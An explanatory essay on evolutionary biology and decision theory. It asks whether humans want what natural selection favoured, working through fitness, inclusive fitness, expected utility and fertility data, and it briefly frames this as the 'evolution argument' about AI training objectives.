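# Do humans want what evolution selected for? Utility functions, fitness and the comparison with AI training

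## What do "utility function", "fitness" and "what evolution selects for" mean?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more offspring than others do. Throughout human evolution, it has shaped what people want as well as how their bodies work. Yet people don't generally want offspring above all else, and most have fewer children than they could. Many use contraception even though they could easily feed another child.

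Biologists and economists study this mismatch for its own sake. It also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), in what can be called the evolution argument. Selection for reproductive success did not produce humans who aim at reproductive success, so training an AI system on an objective may not produce a system that aims at that objective.

Whether the human case is puzzling depends on what we mean by an aim and what selection is supposed to favour.

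### Three senses of "having a goal"

A woman who is saving money so she can have a second child has a goal in the everyday sense. Her mind represents an outcome, and that representation guides what she does.

Her choices may also form a pattern that an economist can summarise with a utility function. This function assigns a number to each outcome so that her choices maximise the expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her choices fit the numbers 0 for no children, 7 for one, 10 for two and 8 for three. A clinic offers her either one child for certain or a treatment that will give her two children or none. If the treatment works half the time, its expected value is 5, which is less than 7, so she takes the single child. If it works four times in five, its expected value is 8, so she takes the treatment. The numbers describe her choices,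 and she need not have them in her head. Economists have proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways. Her utility function peaks at two children, whereas a utility function of "make more humans" would keep rising with every extra human.

The remaining sense is biological. The function of the heart is to pump blood, though a heart has no aims and makes no choices. Similarly, a biologist who says the purpose of parental love is the survival of offspring means that, in the past, parents who felt such love left more descendants than parents who did not, and that is why the feeling is common now.

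Biologists often describe organisms as though they were pursuing something, which makes it easy to confuse one sense with another. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, predicted that species would evolve behaviour such that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters because an organism is an as-if maximiser if one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it maximises some quantity, whether or not it has that aim. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, also use "as if" and call the idea an incredibly useful approximation. How good an approximation it is remains in dispute, but even an animal that was a perfect as-if maximiser of fitness might never have thought about fitness.

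### Hunger, explained twice

The biological sense of "goal" rests on a distinction that the biologist Ernst Mayr drew in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). Functional biologists ask how something works, while evolutionary biologists ask why it is there. Mayr pointed out that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and that evolutionary biologists mean the historical "how come?". His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The causes he listed included that the bird eats insects and would have starved there in winter, and that the history of its species had given it a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right stimuli. Biologists call these ultimate causes. The drop in temperature or the shortening day that sets the bird off is a proximate cause. In an interview for Web of Stories, an online archive of recorded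 recollections, Mayr said that a full explanation of anything in biology requires both kinds of cause.

Eating an apple in the middle of the morning has both a proximate and an ultimate explanation. The proximate explanation is an empty stomach, falling blood sugar and the unpleasant feeling they cause. The ultimate explanation is that animals that looked for food when they were short of it outlived and outbred those that didn't. Both are true and they don't compete. The eater doesn't need to have any of the ultimate explanation in mind, and she would want the apple just as much if she had firmly decided never to have children. Hunger is a proxy want, a motive that selection favoured because acting on it used to raise fitness.

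In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen drew a finer distinction, with four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over the individual's life, what its evolutionary history is, and what survival value it has. Boise State's *Exercise* on these questions, written for students, also uses food as its example. Lucy grabs an apple because she is dizzy and her stomach is grumbling, which explains her behaviour by its mechanism. Development explains Jeremy's preference for salmon over beef, since upbringing and culture teach people what counts as food. Why humans eat meat and gorillas do not is a question about the history of the two lineages. Textbooks usually call mechanism and development "proximate" and history and survival value "ultimate". *Mayr and Tinbergen* (2020), a paper in the philosophy of biology, disputes that the two schemes fit together so neatly,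 but the proximate/ultimate distinction is enough for the question of what people want.

The "for" in "what evolution selects for" suggests somebody with a purpose. Read as a question about causes, the phrase refers only to the differences between organisms that led some of them to leave more descendants.

### Fitness, absolute and relative

A gene often exists in several variants, called alleles, and selection changes how common each one is. Biologists describe this change using fitness, the expected contribution of an allele, or of a type of organism, to later generations.

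"Expected" has its mathematical meaning here. *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, a paper on the philosophy of fitness, gives the example of a wildebeest with a 0.3 probability of leaving no offspring, 0.2 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving three. Its expected number of offspring is (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4, although no wildebeest can have exactly 1.4 calves. One reason to use the expected number instead of the actual number is that luck should not count, since lightning can strike the better-built of two animals. Another is that if fitness were the actual number of offspring, using fitness to explain that number would be circular. Treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency to survive and reproduce, avoids this problem.

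The tendency that matters belongs primarily to a type, such as everyone who carries a certain allele. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) distinguishes the fitness of a type from that of an individual in its particular circumstances, and argues that natural selection fundamentally concerns differences between types. We could therefore learn a great deal about selection from a heritable difference in how many children people tend to have, but almost nothing from one person being childless.

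There is more than one way to put a number on fitness. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness concerns proportions: it is proportional to the fraction of the next generation that one can expect to descend from the type in question. If a type makes up a proportion p of the population now, has fitness w, and the average fitness is w̄, then in the simple case of asexual reproduction its expected proportion in the next generation is

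p′ = p × w / w̄

In a textbook example, two types start with ten individuals each. The first has a fitness of 3 and the second a fitness of 4, so the average is 3.5. After one generation, the second type's share has risen from 50% to 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or about 57%. The average fitness then rises too, because more of the population belongs to the fitter type. After seven generations there are 10 × 3⁷ = 21,870 of the first type and 10 × 4⁷ = 163,840 of the second, which is now about 88% of the population. The first type has multiplied more than two-thousandfold, but its share has fallen to about 12% and will keep falling.

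If the fitnesses are instead 0.75 and 1, and each type starts with a thousand members, then after seven generations about 133 of the first type remain and the second type still numbers a thousand. The population has shrunk by more than 40%, but the second type's share is again 88%, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses. The same strength of selection can therefore occur in a population that is exploding or in one that is slowly declining. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* says that absolute fitness predicts a type's numbers and matters for extinction, whereas relative fitness predicts its share compared with another type and matters for whether a new mutation takes over.

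"Selection favours this allele" is a statement about odds, because even an allele with a real advantage can disappear. Smith and colleagues draw on a classic result of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In a population of constant size, where everyone else leaves one surviving offspring on average, a single new mutant that leaves an average of 1 + s has a chance of only about 2s of escaping early extinction, when s is small and offspring numbers vary in a standard random way. With an advantage of 1%, about 98 in 100 such mutations vanish.

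### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Having children is not the only way in which copies of an allele reach the next generation. A brother or sister may carry the same allele, inherited from the same parent, and so may nieces and nephews. Hamilton set out to count these routes too. His measure, inclusive fitness, is an organism's effects on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, the latter weighted by relatedness. The relatedness r is the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are copies of one's own through recent common ancestors: one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins. (That any two humans have nearly all their DNA in common is beside the point, since r measures the extra resemblance that kinship brings.)

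From this follows the condition that biologists call Hamilton's rule. If helping costs the helper c in fitness and brings the relative a benefit b, selection favours the help when

rb > c

Suppose a woman gives up having one child to help her sister, who can then raise three more children than she otherwise would have. Then r = ½, b = 3 and c = 1, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, and selection favors helping. Following a single rare allele that the woman carries gives the same result. Her own child would have had a one-half chance of inheriting it, so she forgoes half a copy on average. Her sister has a one-half chance of carrying it and, if she does, passes it to any given child half the time. Each niece or nephew therefore has it with probability one-quarter, and three of them carry three-quarters of a copy on average. If the sister raised only two more children, the expected gain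 and loss would be equal. In an earlier short paper, Hamilton wrote that the gain to the relative divided by the loss to the helper must exceed 1/r, which is two for a full sibling and four for a half-sibling. He therefore remarked that an animal acting on this principle would give its life for more than two brothers.

Field biologists have tested the rule on long-tailed tits, small birds some of which help at the nests of others. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that helping lowers a helper's survival rate by 0.23, a loss of 0.0287 expected future offspring when weighted by relatedness. The figures for brood size and chick survival imply that each helper adds about 0.29 male recruits to the population. The average relatedness between helper and brood is 0.16, so the weighted benefit is about 0.047. This is larger than the loss, so the rule is satisfied even though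 helping lowers the helper's own chance of survival.

Hamilton's verbal definition of inclusive fitness starts with an individual's own production of adult offspring, removes whatever is due to the harms and benefits of its social environment, and then adds the weighted effects it has on others. Wild and West explain that the removal avoids counting the same offspring twice. In the example of the sisters, where most of the population doesn't help, the three extra children count toward the helper's inclusive fitness, so they must be removed from the mother's. Some biologists think this leaves out too much, and propose a "folk inclusive fitness" that also includes the help an individual receives. Wild and West reply that these critics have misread the definition, which removes only the effects peculiar to an individual's own surroundings and keeps the social effects that everyone in the population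 experiences.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, insists that Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness are distinct. The rule is a condition for a trait to spread in a population, while inclusive fitness is a property of one organism and makes sense only if the effects of different actors can be added up without overlap. Birch also concedes to critics that the most general version of the rule is close to a tautology, like saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes. This version is good for sorting explanations, but making predictions requires versions with stronger assumptions. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that there are several nested rules, for different ways in which fitness can depend on social behaviour. These points don't affect the sisters' arithmetic,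 where costs and benefits simply add.

### Four things that "make more humans" could mean

With these definitions in hand, "make more humans" turns out to be at least four different goals.

The simplest version of the goal is that there should be more people. Someone who wanted this would be as pleased by a stranger's baby as by her own, and might do best by paying for maternity wards abroad. Selection does not tend to produce this wish for its own sake. If an allele led its carriers to raise everybody's reproduction by the same factor, its fitness w and the population mean w̄ would rise in proportion, so its share would not change. If helping others reduced only the carriers' own reproduction, its share would fall.

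Wanting more children of one's own is different from wanting more surviving descendants. A mother who bears eight children and sees two reach adulthood has more children than a mother who bears four and sees three reach adulthood, but fewer surviving descendants. Hamilton wrote that a definition of fitness should rest on the number of adult offspring. By that measure, the mother of four has higher fitness.

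The personal goal closest to what selection tracks is to increase the share of one's alleles in the population. Whether someone achieves this depends on how many surviving children other people have. Three surviving children are a gain where the average is two and a loss where it is four. The woman who gave up a child for her sister's sake succeeds by this goal but not by the other personal goals, because she has fewer descendants of her own but a larger expected share of alleles. "One's alleles" is still a loose expression. A child receives half of each parent's genes in a new combination, so selection never acts on a person's whole set of genes as a lasting unit.

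Whether contraception conflicts with what evolution selects for depends on which of the four meanings one has in mind. It works against having as many births as possible, but a couple who use it to space their children further apart, and lose fewer of them as a result, may end up with more surviving descendants than their neighbours.

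## Do people have a utility function, and is "make more humans" in it?

The woman who weighed one child for certain against a gamble on two had a utility function because her choices were consistent with one another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly what this consistency requires in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theorem is the usual basis for saying that people have utility functions, but it puts almost no limits on what people want.

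### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, including an option with only one possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
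- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to a gamble that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C. It doesn't matter what C is.

Her preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility,

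EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The woman's numbers for none, one, two and three children were 0, 7, 10 and 8, but 5, 19, 25 and 21 (double each number and add 5) would describe her equally well. What both sets have in common is that one child lies seven-tenths of the way from none to two. One can find this out by varying the success rate of the treatment until she no longer minds whether she gets the treatment or the single child, which happens at 70%.

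Transitivity has a well-known defence. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, she pays for cocoa, then for coffee, and then for tea again, and is three pence poorer. Continuity looks less secure, but Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the many people who feel no probability of death is small enough to accept for £10 would still cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped. Completeness is harder to defend. The mathematician Robert Aumann objected in 1962 that a person may have no honest preference between situations she will never face. The same can be true of situations she does face. She may be unable to rank a third child against a career abroad, yet not be indifferent between them, because if she were, a small pay rise in the career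 would settle the matter.

None of the axioms is about motives. Someone who wants there to be as many humans as possible can satisfy all four, and so can a miser or someone who hopes humanity will die out. Stefánsson stresses that the theorem only allows us to represent a person as maximising expected utility, whether or not she has the numbers in her head. Some philosophers of economics find this unsatisfactory. They want to say that she chose an option because it had the highest expected utility, which they can't do if the numbers merely summarise her choices.

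### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In each choice, one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

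Between A and B, many people choose B, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Between C and D, many of the same people choose C, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well go for the larger prize. In both pairs the riskier option pays $9 more on average.

No utility function over these sums of money fits both choices. Let the utility of $0 be 0. Someone who prefers B to A must have

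u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400)

and therefore 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500). But preferring C to D requires 0.33 × u($2,500) to be the larger of the two. Within each pair the last column is the same for both options, so by independence it should make no difference, and without that column the two choices are identical.

Leonard Savage, who developed a version of the theory for cases where the probabilities are unknown, made the same pair of choices, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake and changed his mind. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the choices were not a mistake, and in her alternative theory a rational person may give extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes. Psychologists and behavioural economists have mostly tried to predict what people do rather than settle what is rational. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, for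 example, losses count for more than equal gains.

Small bets raise another difficulty besides the Allais choices. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, which sounds like ordinary caution. He proved that if she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. The economist Ken Binmore defends the standard theory by replying that although rival theories predict better in some experiments, no single rival does better across all of them. People seem to have utility functions only approximately, at least where money and risk are concerned.

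### Why some utility function always fits

Another way to deal with the Allais choices is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Someone who chooses A and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after passing up a guaranteed $2,400, and she can expect to be upset. If "$0 and disappointment" is a different outcome from plain "$0", it can have a lower utility, and the contradiction disappears.

People do feel disappointment, but if we can defend the theory by redescribing outcomes, it is not clear where to stop. Grace (2021), in an essay on what consistent preferences imply, repeats an observation others had made before, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Her example is a creature that just twitches on the ground. If we assign 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises utility with every twitch. We can construct a utility function in the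 same way for a nun, a father of twelve or someone who keeps changing her mind about having children. If this is all that having a utility function means, then everyone has one, and we learn nothing about a person by saying so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. One is to accept this and treat the theory as a way of organising descriptions of people's beliefs and desires. The other is to restrict which differences between outcomes may count. The restriction can be empirical, in which case a description must be reasonably simple and fit the person's preferences as a whole. It can also be based on what someone may reasonably care about.

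The claim has content only if we fix the description of outcomes in advance and use the numbers from some choices to predict others. Suppose we decide that only the number of children matters to the woman at the clinic. Her numbers then imply that she would rather have an even chance of one or two children, with an expected utility of 8.5, than three for certain, with a utility of 8. If she chooses the three, the numbers were wrong. We could keep them by adding "the relief of having it settled" to the outcome, but if we allow such additions, no choice she makes could show that the numbers are wrong.

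Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, makes the same point about economic models, which are empirically empty if the modeller may include anything at all among a person's values. He adds that even a value people really hold may explain nothing when it is included. For example, many parents in parts of East Asia prefer sons. A model that includes a strong preference for sons will reproduce their choices, but it won't explain where the preference came from or why it persists, which is what needed explaining. Sterelny therefore sees some merit in the crude model of a person who cares only about material gain. Nobody is like that, but material gains are observable, so we can check how closely people's behaviour matches the model's.

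Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people adapt to their circumstances, do something similar with fitness in place of wealth. Their models can succeed in one area of life and fail in another. Schulz (2014) explains in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* that fitness and utility will often rank options in the same order, because an organism that prefers what is biologically good for it tends to do better. But in a species with culture, a preference for whatever is popular or entertaining can spread even if it lowers fitness. So even if people want to eat what used to keep them alive, we can't infer from this how many children they want.

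### Children in an economist's utility function

The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro did fix in advance how children enter a utility function, in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility* (1988), and *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (1989). Their parents are altruistic, which means that a parent's utility depends on her children's utility as well as on her own consumption:

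U = u(c) + α × n^(1−ε) × U′

Here c is the parent's own consumption, n is her number of children and U′ is each child's utility. The parameter α measures how much she cares about an only child, and ε measures how quickly her concern for each child falls as the family grows. Both are between 0 and 1. If both are one-half, an only child has a weight of 0.5, while four children have a weight of 0.25 each, or 1 in total. Having four times as many children therefore only doubles their total weight.

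The children have children too, and their utility has the same form. Substituting it again and again turns the parent's utility into a sum over her whole dynasty:

U = u(c₀) + α × N₁^(1−ε) × u(c₁) + α² × N₂^(1−ε) × u(c₂) + …

where N₁ is the number of her children, N₂ the number of her grandchildren, and c₁ and c₂ are what each of them consumes.

A simple example with one generation shows what such a parent does. Suppose she has 80 units of wealth to spend on children, each child costs 10 units to raise, and she divides the rest equally among them to live on. Let ε be one-half and let a child's utility be the fourth root of what it has to live on. α multiplies the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect her choice. Without it, three children are worth 3.50 to her, four are worth 3.56 and five are worth 3.50, so she has four and each has 10 units to live on. A parent who wanted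 only the largest number would have eight and leave them nothing. If the cost of raising a child doubles to 20, the altruistic parent has two children, and each has 20 units to live on.

This is a simple version of one of Becker and Barro's main results, that consumption per person rises and falls with the cost of producing descendants. In their full model, families are larger when parents are more altruistic or interest rates are higher, and smaller when technology improves faster. A richer parent has more children if the cost of raising a child stays the same, but that cost usually rises with the parent's wages, because much of it is pay lost by taking time off work.

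These parents value descendants, even distant ones, but they aren't trying to have as many as possible. If we set ε to zero and u to 1 regardless of consumption, the sum becomes 1 + αN₁ + α²N₂ + …, which is a count of descendants with later generations discounted. The model differs from this count by including how well the descendants live and by giving each one less weight in a larger family. It also leaves out genes and other people's children, so an adopted child could take the place of a biological one, and the parent doesn't care how many children her neighbours have.

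### How many children people want

When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 for the ideal number of children in a family, the average answer was 2.7. Tomáš Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan combined surveys from across Europe in *Two Is Best?* (2014) and found that two was the dominant ideal. These questions are usually about families in general, and respondents don't commit to anything by answering. Still, hardly anyone names eight, though many couples could have that many children.

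The number that people achieve is lower. According to the Pew Research Center, American women who were in their early forties in 2016 had had 2.07 children on average. Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) compared what women born in the early 1970s had intended in their early twenties with how many children they eventually had, in the United States and 19 European countries, and found that they generally fell short. Many people therefore want more children than they have, but the shortfall is typically a fraction of a child. (Whether falling birth rates mean that human wants have come apart from fitness is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

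Some people don't want children. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2022) surveyed adults in Michigan and classed about 22% as childfree, meaning they had no children and did not want any. In a Pew survey published in 2024, 47% of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely ever to have children, and 57% of this group said a major reason was that they didn't want to. Others mentioned money, the state of the world or not having found the right partner, and some of them would presumably want children in other circumstances.

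Other people strongly want a child, and the wish doesn't feel like a calculation. Gary and Sandra Brase (2012) studied what people call baby fever, a sudden longing for a baby to hold and look after. Both men and women reported it, women more often and more strongly. It went with pleasant experiences of babies, such as holding one. Unpleasant experiences, such as crying and dirty nappies, weakened it, as did thoughts of the money a child would cost and the freedom a parent would lose.

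Sperm donation separates that wish from a wish for genetic offspring. A donor gives up some time and has no child to bring up. In Britain, up to ten families may use one donor at licensed clinics, so a man with two children of his own could have a dozen or more. Outside such limits, one man had fathered at least 550 children by 2023, when a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating. Yet sperm banks pay donors and still have to advertise for them. If men wanted above all to have as many genetic children as they could, they would be paying to donate.

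So few men donate for other reasons too. Many have never thought of it, some dislike the idea that a stranger may one day get in touch, and clinics are selective. Allan Pacey and colleagues (2023) followed more than 11,000 men who applied to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States, and the bank released samples for use from fewer than one in twenty. But over half of the applicants dropped out of their own accord, which people would not do if having more genetic children were what they wanted most.

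### Three imaginary offers

In ordinary life, wanting children and wanting to spread one's genes lead to much the same behaviour. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) uses thought experiments to separate the two desires.

In one of them, a stranger remarks that enjoying scenery and art is an inefficient way to raise one's fitness. He offers to replace the enjoyment with a module that raises fitness more, for instance by getting the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If a love of art helps to attract mates, he will make the person more attractive in some other way. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would not, and he expects his readers to feel the same. Some people might refuse because they don't trust the stranger to operate on their brain, but most would feel that they were losing something even if the operation were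 sure to work, and they would feel it without first estimating the effect on their fitness. The example shows that people value beauty for itself, but not whether they also value fitness.

A harsher offer is to be killed now and replaced by something that uses the same atoms to spread one's genes as effectively as those atoms can. Refusing shows little by itself, because most people would refuse to die for most things. But Soares says he would gladly be replaced by something that pursued what he would value on full reflection, so fear of death does not explain his refusal. Readers who would refuse both offers learn only that they value fitness less than their own life and everything in it. Many parents would die to save a child, but they would do it for that child, and the replacement might not value the children they already have.

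Soares also asks parents to imagine that their children will "transition to silicon" and so no longer have genomes. If this wouldn't destroy almost everything valuable about the children, then the parents didn't care about the genes. A commenter, TurnTrout, objected that inclusive fitness is too loosely defined for the example to work. Our ancestors' reproductive history is equally compatible with counting only DNA and with counting the same information written in binary, and on the second definition nothing need be lost. This is a fair objection to the silicon version, but adoption is a real case that avoids it. Adoptive parents love their children even though they usually share no more genes with them than with a stranger's children, whether the genes are written in DNA or in binary.

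Soares considers a more general objection, that selection should already have made any small change to human psychology that would greatly increase fitness. People, with their love of art and of particular children, might therefore be about as good at spreading their genes as anything similar to a human could be. He calls this reasonable, but replies that being human is still not what being a fitness optimiser feels like. TurnTrout doubts that selection would already have made such changes. Selection can't directly adjust something like a person's readiness to cheat when she knows what she stands to gain, so a small psychological change may not be genetically achievable.

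Sperm donation suggests that the premise is false today. If the man with two children had a mild taste for donating, no stronger than many people's taste for gardening, and ten families each had one child by him, he would have twelve children instead of two. Selection has not had time to produce such a taste, since sperm banks have existed for only a few generations. At most, then, the objection could show that people in their ancestral environment behaved much as if they were maximising fitness, not that they ever had fitness as an aim.

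### Which of the four goals people have

Some people want there to be more humans, usually for moral, religious or political reasons. But this is rarely why people have children. A couple who had saved for fertility treatment would not be satisfied if their money instead paid for two births in another country.

Most people want children of their own, so any reasonable utility function for them would include that wish. But it would be one of many (a later section covers why selection gave people so many wants), and the utility stops rising after two or three children. A sizeable minority don't want children, or don't want them enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

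People care intensely whether their children survive, and some look forward to grandchildren, so the goal of having more surviving descendants seems a better fit. But few people would have a number in mind if asked how many great-grandchildren they wanted, and most would rather hear that their great-grandchildren will be happy than that there will be twenty of them. In this respect, Becker and Barro's formula is closer to what people want than a count of descendants is.

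Almost nobody wants to increase the share of their alleles in the population. That share also depends on how many children other people have, so anyone who wanted to increase it would have reason to be pleased to learn that an unrelated neighbour was infertile, but people usually feel sorry for the neighbour.

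## Does natural selection maximise anything?

People might have behaved in their ancestral environment as though they were maximising fitness, without ever having it as an aim. We would expect this if natural selection itself maximised fitness. Behavioural ecologists often start from the assumption that it does, but most population geneticists, who calculate how allele frequencies change, doubt that this assumption is justified. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) separates four claims that people make when they say selection maximises fitness.

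| | Where evolution comes to rest | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises the average |
| Fitness of each individual | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the fittest trait feasible for it | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

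Selection might always increase fitness, and populations might settle at maximum fitness, but neither claim implies the other. For example, a population's fitness might always rise and still level off below the maximum.

### The average fitness of a population

The claims about averages go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured evolution as a landscape in which height stands for average fitness and selection drives the population up the nearest hill. The picture is accurate if only one gene matters, mating is random, selection acts only through survival, and the fitness of a genotype doesn't depend on how common it is, but it can fail otherwise.

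In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak. A simpler case shows how average fitness can fall when two genes interact. Suppose each organism has one copy of each gene. Allele A works well with B, and a with b, so AB and ab organisms have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Initially, half the population is AB and half is ab, so the average is 1. If they mate at random, half the matings pair an AB with an ab, and if the two genes are inherited independently, half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has the lower fitness, and the average drops to 0.875. Mismatched organisms leave fewer offspring, but each round of mating produces more of them, and the average keeps falling towards 0.82 as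 long as the alleles stay equally common.

A defender of Wright's picture could answer that selection is still pushing uphill here and the reshuffling of genes is pushing down. This answer doesn't work when an organism's fitness depends on what the others are doing. Take a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Individuals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let the payoff be the number of surviving offspring, and let offspring be copies of their one parent. If a proportion p of the population cooperates, a cooperator can expect 3p offspring and a defector 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The defector is always ahead, by 1 + p. The average over the whole population is

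p × 3p + (1 − p) × (1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does. If one individual in ten defects at the start, the cooperators are all but gone within eight generations:

| Generation | Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
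| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

This example has no mating, mutation or luck, so selection alone lowers the average. It also makes the population settle at the lowest average it could have.

Plants may have gone through something similar. Kaj Sotala's essay *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* retells a textbook example about a bush that bears a lot of fruit. Some of the bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take the water and nutrients the neighbours would have used, so trees replace bushes. But growing a trunk takes a lot of resources, and once every plant has one, the trees shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

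According to Birch, more than fifty years of work has shown that when fitness depends on gene frequencies, average fitness doesn't reliably increase and is rarely at a maximum when evolution stops.

### The fitness of each individual

When everyone in the dilemma defects, average fitness is as low as it can be, but no individual could do better by changing. A lone cooperator among defectors would have no offspring instead of one. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. If "the fittest trait feasible" means the best response, the dilemma is no objection to the claim that individuals maximise their fitness at equilibrium. This makes the claim about individuals more promising than the one about averages.

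Sickle-cell anaemia does count against it. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some resistance to malaria, people with two copies have the disease, and people with none have neither. Suppose that where malaria is common these three groups have fitnesses of 1, 0 and 0.9. Selection then holds the allele at a frequency of one in eleven. At that point about 17% of people have one copy and nearly everyone else has none, so more than four-fifths of the population lacks the fittest trait. (The average, 0.909, is the highest that any frequency of the allele would give. With a single gene and fixed fitnesses, Wright's picture works even though the claim about individuals fails.)

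The biologist Peter Hammerstein replies by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that may make several temporary stops, depending on the details of its genetics, before it reaches a final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, because a mutation might one day give resistance to malaria without the anaemia, and it would then spread. Hammerstein argues that the population must be at a Nash equilibrium only at the final stop. Birch accepts the reasoning but points out that it depends on the environment having stayed the same for long enough and on mutation being able to get round the genetic obstacles, and theory can't establish either.

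The remaining claim, that selection reliably moves a population towards the state where each individual is at its best, fails because an allele can spread without bringing the population closer to that state. In some populations the changes go in a circle. Sotala gives the example of bacteria that make a toxin along with its antidote. While they are rare, they kill their competitors and spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, and bacteria that no longer make it take over. The antidote is then a waste too, and disappears. The population now has no defence, so bacteria with the toxin and the antidote can spread again. The fitter type spreads at each stage, but after a full cycle the bacteria are no better adapted than they were at the start.

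### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his wording, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher knew that average fitness can still fall, and in 1941 he constructed an example. The theorem seems to rule this out because variance, which measures how much individuals differ, can't be negative.

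George Price proposed a way out of this contradiction in 1972, and the mathematician Warren Ewens later brought it to wider notice. On their reading the theorem is about one part of the change in average fitness. Each allele has an average effect, roughly the change in fitness we would see if we gave one more copy of it to an individual picked at random. Suppose these effects keep their present values while the allele frequencies change as they really do. The resulting change in average fitness, with separate generations, is

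partial change = V / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness and V is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that the average effects account for.

The dilemma shows how this can be true while the average falls. In generation 0, cooperators have 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6. All the variation is between these two types, so V is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)², or 0.325. Dividing by the average of 2.89 gives a rise of 0.11. If each type had kept having as many offspring as before, the larger share of defectors would have raised the average by that amount, to 3.00. But the spread of defectors lowered the fitness of both types, and the average fell to 2.82 in generation 1.

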